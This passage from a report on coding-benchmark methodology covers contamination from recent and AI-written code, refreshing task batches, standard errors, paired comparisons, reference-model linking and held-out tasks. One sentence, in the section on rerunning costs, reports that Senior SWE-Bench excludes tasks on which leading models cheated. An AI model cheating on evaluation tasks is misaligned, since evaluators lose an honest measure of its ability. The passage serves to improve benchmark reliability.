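The source of the code changed at almost the same time as AI assistants spread. Functions from before April 2022 came from The Stack v2, which has no minimum star count, while later functions came only from newly created projects with more than 50 stars. Popular projects may follow common conventions more closely, which would make the last line of a function easier to guess.

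Copying could also have raised the later scores. Cao and colleagues used a version of The Stack v2 with duplicates removed, but they don't describe removing duplicates from the new projects. As the RepoBench results showed, a new repository can contain code that is years old. Cao and colleagues compared the yearly groups and found low average similarity, but an average over thousands of pairs of functions would stay low even if several dozen of the 2023 functions were exact copies of older code.

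The change of source doesn't fully explain the scores. The 2022 sample includes functions from the new projects, so its scores should fall between those for 2021 and 2023. They are lower than both, though for StarCoder the dip is small enough to be chance. The researchers could check the effect of the source by splitting the 2022 sample at the end of March. If functions from the new projects were already easier to complete in 2022, the way the researchers chose projects would be the likelier explanation. A better test would apply the same star minimum and removal of duplicates to every year.

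The study shows that models don't always score lower on more recent code. Using recent code may still prevent contamination, because none of the models tested could have trained on functions written after October 2023 unless those functions were copied from older code. The study also tested models on guessing the last line of a function, which is a different skill from fixing a bug across a repository.

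### AI-written code in recent repositories

AI-written code is much more common now than when Cao and colleagues collected their samples, although estimates of its share depend on the method. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that AI generated 29–30% of the Python functions written by US contributors on GitHub by the end of 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI and found visible traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. This is a minimum because many developers use AI without leaving traces, but AI organisations may also use these tools more than other developers do.

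Popular projects contain AI-written code too, so a star minimum does little to keep it out of a benchmark. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) confirmed AI-written commits in 6,699 repositories with at least 100 stars, the minimum that SWE-Bench++ uses. It found traces of 29 coding tools.

AI-written code can hide contamination in a before-and-after comparison, because its familiar style can make it easy for a model even though it was never in the training data. If memorised answers add 5 points to a model's score on older tasks, and a familiar AI style adds 5 points on newer tasks, the score will not appear to drop after the cutoff. A control model solves this problem only if the AI style helps both models equally. Code written by an earlier version of a model may be especially easy for that model to predict, which would give an unfair advantage to the companies whose assistants are most popular.

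There seems to be little direct evidence of how AI-written code affects scores on fresh bug-fixing benchmarks. The effect is probably smaller than in Cao and colleagues' study, because a patch can pass the tests even if it looks nothing like the original. The effect could still matter when the tests are too strict, for example when they require a particular function name. If an AI assistant wrote both the fix and its tests, a related model may be more likely to choose that name.

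*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) uses a method that could help test this. It used developers' comments to find 42,792 functions and similar pieces of code that AI had probably written. For comparison, it took code from before the first AI-marked commit in each repository, but excluded the project's earliest period, when code is often less mature. A researcher could test a model on both sets, using one whose cutoff is earlier than all of this code. If the model completed the AI-written functions more accurately, even after the researcher removed copies and matched the functions for length and complexity, Cao and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

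A benchmark builder can already record whether the reference patch lists an AI co-author or has another visible marker of AI use, and report scores for marked and unmarked tasks separately. The unmarked group will still contain some AI-written code. Requiring review by a person other than the author would remove some of the most automated changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that fewer than 30% of pull requests from "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, had such a review. But review doesn't make AI-written code less predictable, so the builder should keep the marker in the task's record even for reviewed changes.

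## Refreshing the selection without losing comparability

A benchmark made from recent code usually has fewer eligible tasks for newer models, because their training cutoffs are later. Its builder can collect newer tasks, but then last year's models and this year's models have taken different tests, and the scores alone don't show whether the models improved or the tasks got easier. Each refresh should change as little as possible, and some models should attempt both the old tasks and the new ones.

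### What a refresh can change

The smallest refresh keeps the same projects and moves only the date window, so the builder collects fixes that have appeared since the last batch. This gives the closest match with earlier tasks, but the supply of new tasks shrinks as some projects become inactive.

Rerunning the search also changes the list of projects, even with the same thresholds, because stars accumulate. A project with 900 stars in April misses a minimum of 1,000 but may pass it by October. Whatever the cause, SWE-bench-Live's list grew quickly. Its first release in May 2025 had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and a month later it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, according to the project's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The benchmark gained 246 tasks and 71 repositories, so the new tasks came largely from projects that earlier scores did not cover.

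A benchmark that selects repositories by creation date has to replace all of them as they age. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) asks models to write functions inside Python repositories that were created in the previous six months and have more than 50 stars, a permissive licence and unit tests. Six months later, none of those repositories qualifies. Li and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are not comparable.

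EvoCodeBench does keep one feature of its mix fixed, the share of functions that stand alone. That share is 27%, and the other 73% use other code from the project, the same split as in 500 real repositories. A builder can hold other features steady in the same way, such as the size of the reference patch or the share of tasks from each subject. Otherwise, the subject mix could easily drift. Of the 275 functions in the first version of EvoCodeBench, 120 come from scientific and engineering software and only one from security software.

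New thresholds, a new programming language or new test conditions make what is really a new benchmark, and the version number should show this.

| Change | Example | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to a faulty task | A looser test for one task | 2.4 to 2.4.1 |
| Date window | The same projects, three months later | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| Repository list | The same query finds 20 more projects | 2.5 to 2.6, with a list of additions and removals |
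| Thresholds, language or test conditions | The star minimum falls from 500 to 100 | 2.6 to 3.0 |

### The refresh procedure

1. **Rerun the saved query.** The builder takes the query from the selection manifest, runs it unchanged, and saves the new results beside the old ones.
2. **Move the date window.** The new window starts where the last one ended. The builder should wait the same time after each window closes, say 60 days, before collecting tasks. Developers probably fix simple bugs sooner, so a batch collected the next day would contain too many of them.
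3. **Recheck each repository.** Projects change their licences, stop merging fixes or move elsewhere. A project that no longer qualifies supplies no new tasks, but its earlier tasks can stay in their own batch.
4. **Remove duplicates of earlier tasks.** Developers often copy a fix to an older release of their software, or undo a fix and apply it again later. Both produce a new pull request with an old answer. The builder should compare each new reference patch with all the earlier ones, and repeat the search of open training corpora.
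5. **Validate.** New tasks go through the same installation and repeated test runs as the first batch. It is also worth rerunning some old reference patches, because a test that depends on today's date or on an outside website can stop working.
6. **Issue a numbered version.** The builder leaves published versions unchanged, so that a score always refers to a known list of tasks.
7. **Mark the tasks each model may have seen.** The builder applies the eligibility rule to every model and task, and updates the marks if a company discloses a different cutoff.

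### Schedules in practice

For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates with almost no manual work. In September 2025, the SWE-bench-Live team decided to add 50 newly verified tasks to its test set each month. The team froze the smaller "lite" and "verified" sets to keep leaderboard comparisons fair and limit the cost of testing. The lite set has 300 tasks, 50 from each month, October 2024 through March 2025.

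A frozen set gives every model the same tasks, but newer models soon have training cutoffs later than those tasks. When the SWE-bench-Live team published results for Claude 4.5, it warned that the model's training data might include the answers, because the data ran to July 2025, four months past the end of the lite set. By March 2026, the latest changes on the benchmark's data page affected separate sets for other languages and for Windows, so the team seems to have shifted some of its effort from adding recent tasks to covering other kinds of task.

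SWE-rebench publishes tasks in dated batches, and its leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) has 57 tasks from 46 repositories for February 2026. Readers can choose a range of dates, and a red mark identifies models released after some of the tasks in that range were created. Under this cautious rule, a new model has no unmarked score at first. For example, GPT-5.4's version name includes the date 5 March 2026, so every February task counts as one it may have seen.

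The next batch was larger because it covered a longer period. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, and says that SWE-rebench moved from small monthly updates to larger batches to test models on a broader range of problems and make the results more robust. The batch averaged about 44 tasks a month, fewer than in February.

A reader could get a similar number of tasks by combining two monthly batches, but only for models that SWE-rebench had tested in both months. The leaderboard shows "N/A" for any model whose tests don't cover the whole range. In a single large batch, every model attempts all 110 tasks, but if a model is released just after the window opens, it may be two or three months before there is a batch it can't have seen.

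Andriushchenko, a member of the SWE-rebench team, also keeps the older batches available. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 Python tasks in monthly sets, all with Docker images, so outsiders can rerun any month.

EvoCodeBench had the simplest plan, a new version about every six months. Li and colleagues named the first one 2403, for March 2024. About a year later, the benchmark's Hugging Face page still had only that version. Its 25 repositories dated from October 2023 to March 2024, after the September 2023 cutoff that Li and colleagues gave for most code models of the time. A model trained on code from 2025 could have seen all of them. Users should check the date of a benchmark's latest batch rather than rely on promised updates.

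### How precise a score can a small batch give?

A batch is a sample of all the tasks that the builder might have collected. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error from this sampling is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a resolved rate of 65%, this gives the following figures:

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 6.3 | ±12.4 |
| 110 | 4.5 | ±8.9 |
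| 350 | 2.5 | ±5.0 |

Nearly doubling the batch reduces the margin of error by only 28%. A margin of 5 points requires about 350 tasks, which would take six months to collect at February's rate. These margins are slightly too narrow if several tasks come from the same project and resemble each other.

The best February score was 65.3%, for Claude Opus 4.6. A 12-point margin of error around it includes the scores of the top 25 entries. The leaderboard lists a much smaller error of 0.66 points for that score, but this measures only the variation between five runs on the same 57 tasks.

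Repeated runs barely reduce the sampling error. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so further runs would mostly add information about the remaining six. Judging by the published figures, five runs lower the total error from about 6.3 points to 6.2, and an unlimited number would lower it to 6.1. With 285 attempts per model, attempting 285 tasks once gives a far more precise score than attempting 57 tasks five times. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how reliable a model is.

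*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for seven models on 100 tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark. The margins of error from task sampling ranged from 3.3 to 5.5 points, and those from repeated runs ranged from 0.4 to 1.9. The benchmark's partial credit also improves precision. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% with a margin of 4.7 points, whereas a single pass-or-fail attempt at each of 100 tasks would have had a margin of about 9.

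#### Why paired comparisons are tighter

Most people read a leaderboard to find out which of two models is better. If both models attempted the same tasks, a batch that happens to be easy raises both scores, and most of that increase cancels out in the difference between them.

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 110 tasks. A solves 71 and B solves 66, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If they had attempted separate batches of 110, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±12.8 points. On a shared batch, only tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the difference. If A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 5, the margin falls to about ±6.8 points, about half as wide but still too wide to name a winner.

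Pairing narrows the margin of error more when the two models' results are more strongly correlated across tasks. If the models have standard errors *a* and *b* and their results have correlation *r*, the standard error of the difference is √(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*). On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, and the correlation was only 0.42. Treating the scores as unrelated would give a margin of about ±7.2 points, while the paired interval ran from −1.4 to 9.7, or about 5.6 points either way. For Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, pairing reduced the margin from about 5.0 points to 2.9.

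Builders should therefore publish the result of every model on every task, since nobody can calculate a paired margin from the averages alone.

### Linking batches of different difficulty

A refresh removes this advantage, because models tested on different batches have no tasks in common. Scores can change a lot between batches. On SWE-rebench, Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% in January 2026 and 58.5% in February, while Kimi K2 Thinking went from 43.8% to 57.4%, so Kimi K2.5 moved ahead.

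Both the tasks and the test conditions changed between those months. In February, SWE-rebench removed worked examples from the instructions and dropped its limit of 80 steps per task. For some tasks, it also began giving models the names of functions that the tests call. The scores don't show how much of the rise came from each change. A builder changing the test conditions should first run a few models on one batch under both the old and new ones. SWE-rebench had done this for the step limit in September 2025. Doubling the limit raised the score of one version of GPT-5 from 36.3% to 38.3% on the same tasks, which suggests that the limit alone explains little of the later jump.

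#### Rerunning reference models

To compare an old batch of tasks with a new one, the builder can test a few fixed reference models on both. Suppose a reference model solves 60% of the old batch and 50% of the new one. Its odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1, so the new tasks are harder. If a new model solves 62% of the new batch, its odds are 1.63. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.45, so the new model would probably have solved about 71% of the old batch if it had never seen the answers.

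The reference models' training cutoffs must fall before both batches. If a reference model trained on the old batch, some of its 60% comes from memorized answers. The new batch then looks harder than it is, and the adjustment overstates the new model's performance. Models with downloadable weights make the best references, because anyone can keep an exact copy and run it years later.

The adjustment assumes that harder tasks affect all models equally. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives some support for this. It fits a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, to the results of 134 systems on 500 tasks. Each system has one ability *θ* and each task one difficulty *z*, and the chance of success depends only on *θ* − *z*. Fitted to 80% of the results, the Rasch model gave a randomly chosen success from the remaining 20% a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure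 94% of the time.

That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the 134 systems may differ so much in strength that their order is easy to predict. The leading models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar averages on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks. One model did better on eight of those tasks and the other on six. If a new batch contains more of the tasks that suit one model, using the other model's scores to link the batches will give wrong results.

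Using several reference models reduces this problem. With 110 tasks in each batch, scores near 65% and a correlation of 0.5 between any two models, an adjusted score has a margin of error of roughly ±13 points with one reference model and ±10 with four. Adjusted scores are useful for spotting a batch that is much easier or harder than the last, but they can't rank models that are only a few points apart. The error also grows with each batch added to the chain.

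#### Keeping some tasks in both batches

The builder can also carry some old tasks into the new batch. Old models' saved results on these tasks allow a paired comparison with new models without rerunning the old ones. However, these are the tasks a new model is most likely to have seen, so they work well only if the builder has kept them private or the model's training cutoff predates them. With 30 shared tasks, the comparison is also very imprecise.

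For both methods, the main results should give a separate score for each window, along with the number of tasks and the share of them that the model may have seen. A single average over all dates would rise or fall as the mix of batches changed, even if the models stayed the same.

### The cost of rerunning old models

SWE-rebench lists a cost per problem for each of the 34 systems with February results. If that is the cost of one attempt, five runs of all 34 systems on the 57 tasks would cost about $6,700. Claude Code, at $4.91 per problem, accounts for about a fifth of this. Rerunning three or four reference models adds little cost.

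Longer tasks cost much more. Snorkel AI (2026) updated the results of Senior SWE-Bench, its benchmark of 100 long tasks, in July 2026, and describes running tens of thousands of trials, which took considerable time and money. The update also changed which tasks counted. The leaderboard leaves out any task on which a leading model cheated, and the number left out fell from 12 to five because the extra trials gave each model enough honest attempts. A model's score could therefore change between versions even though the benchmark had no new tasks.

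Most benchmark builders eventually stop testing old models. Of the 97 entries on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, 63 have no February result. The team added GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on 14 January 2026 and retired it on 20 March, nine weeks later. SWE-rebench could resume testing such a model while its owner still offers it, but outsiders can't rerun a model once its owner withdraws it from service.

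Builders can prepare for this by having at least two reference models attempt each pair of neighbouring batches before either model disappears. They should also save every patch a model produces, along with its score. If someone later finds a faulty test, the builder can correct it and regrade the saved patches, even those from models that no longer exist.

### Keeping tasks hidden: ExpertCrowd-SWE

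A held-out set avoids much of this work because unpublished tasks can stay in use for longer. Evaluators can then run old and new models on the same tasks, so paired comparisons remain possible.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks, of which Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 in November 2026 and held out 76. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote the tasks for open-source projects they knew well. Each engineer started from a specific commit, usually from August or September 2026, and wrote a short change request, a solution and a program to grade other solutions. The rules excluded any bug that someone had already fixed in public. Excluding these bugs is a stronger safeguard than holding out tasks made from merged fixes, as SWE-Bench Pro does. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) also keeps 50 of its 100 tasks private, but it takes them from real pull requests, so a model may have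 trained on the answers even if nobody leaked the tasks.

Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. They also watch the original projects for changes that overlap with their solutions, because some tasks come from long-standing open issues that the projects' developers may fix at any time. They acknowledge that the surrounding code is public and probably in training data.

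Hidden tasks still lose some of their protection when they are used. Testing a commercial model sends the change request and parts of the code to the company that runs it, although the agent cannot access the reference solution or grader. If a company tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, that score will overstate the model's ability even if no tasks leaked into the training data.

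Benchmarks with hidden tasks also need linking. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their first 100 tasks to be difficult for current leading models, and they plan to add more rounds. If they choose the next round in the same way against stronger models, it will probably be harder, and scores will fall for that reason alone.

#### What outsiders have to trust

| Approach | What outsiders can check | What they must trust |
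|---|---|---|
| New public batches | The tasks, tests and dates, and any score they can afford to rerun | The stated training cutoffs, unless the builder uses release dates |
| Held-out tasks made from public fixes | The public tasks | That the hidden tasks are fair and private, and that the model did not train on the fixes |
| Held-out tasks with unpublished fixes | The public tasks and their graders | That the hidden tasks and graders are fair, that nobody has leaked them, and that the builder ran the tests as described |

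Hidden tasks raise a concern about fairness because outsiders cannot audit them in the same way as public ones. Because OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, it could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. ExpertCrowd-SWE has better checks than most benchmarks. A task is accepted only if its reference solution gets full marks and the unchanged project gets zero, and a senior engineer reviews each task. However, the company that made the tasks also organised the reviews.

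The 24 released tasks allow a partial check. If they were a random sample and an outside audit found no faults, outsiders could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 10 of the 100 tasks were faulty. If the builder picked the best 24 to release, the audit would be weak evidence about the other 76. Outsiders could also ask for separate scores on the released and unreleased tasks, since a model that trained on the released tasks should do better on them. With so few public tasks, the gap for a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would have to exceed about 11 points to be convincing.

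A builder with a steady supply of tasks can combine the two approaches by holding out part of each new batch and publishing it when the next batch is ready. Models are then tested on some unpublished tasks, and outsiders can inspect every task within a few months. For most builders this seems better than permanent secrecy, though the held-out tasks can no longer serve as hidden tests once they are published.

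### When to retire a batch

The builder should remove a batch from the main ranking once most of the models people want to compare could have trained on it. For public batches, the timing is fairly predictable because the builder knows the task dates and can compare them with the training cutoffs of new models. Held-out batches have no such date, but the builder should retire one if someone leaks its tasks or a project publishes the same fix.

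High scores are another reason to refresh the selection. The testing company Vals AI has archived its results for SWE-bench Verified. Its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page shows the three leading models between 96.2% and 97.0% on 1 September 2026. Only four of the 500 tasks separate first place from third, and OpenAI had found serious faults in many more tasks than that. Such a benchmark can still show that a small model is weak, but it can't rank the best models.

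Faulty tests can justify retiring a batch at any age. If the faults affect only a few tasks, the builder can remove those tasks, issue a corrected version and recalculate every model's score from the saved results. If they affect nearly a third, as in SWE-Bench Pro, starting again is probably easier.

Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to retire public tasks periodically. A builder who does this could release an equal number of hidden tasks each time to give outsiders a new sample to audit. The retired tasks and each model's results on them should stay online, because they may be the only way to compare a new model with one that nobody can run any more.
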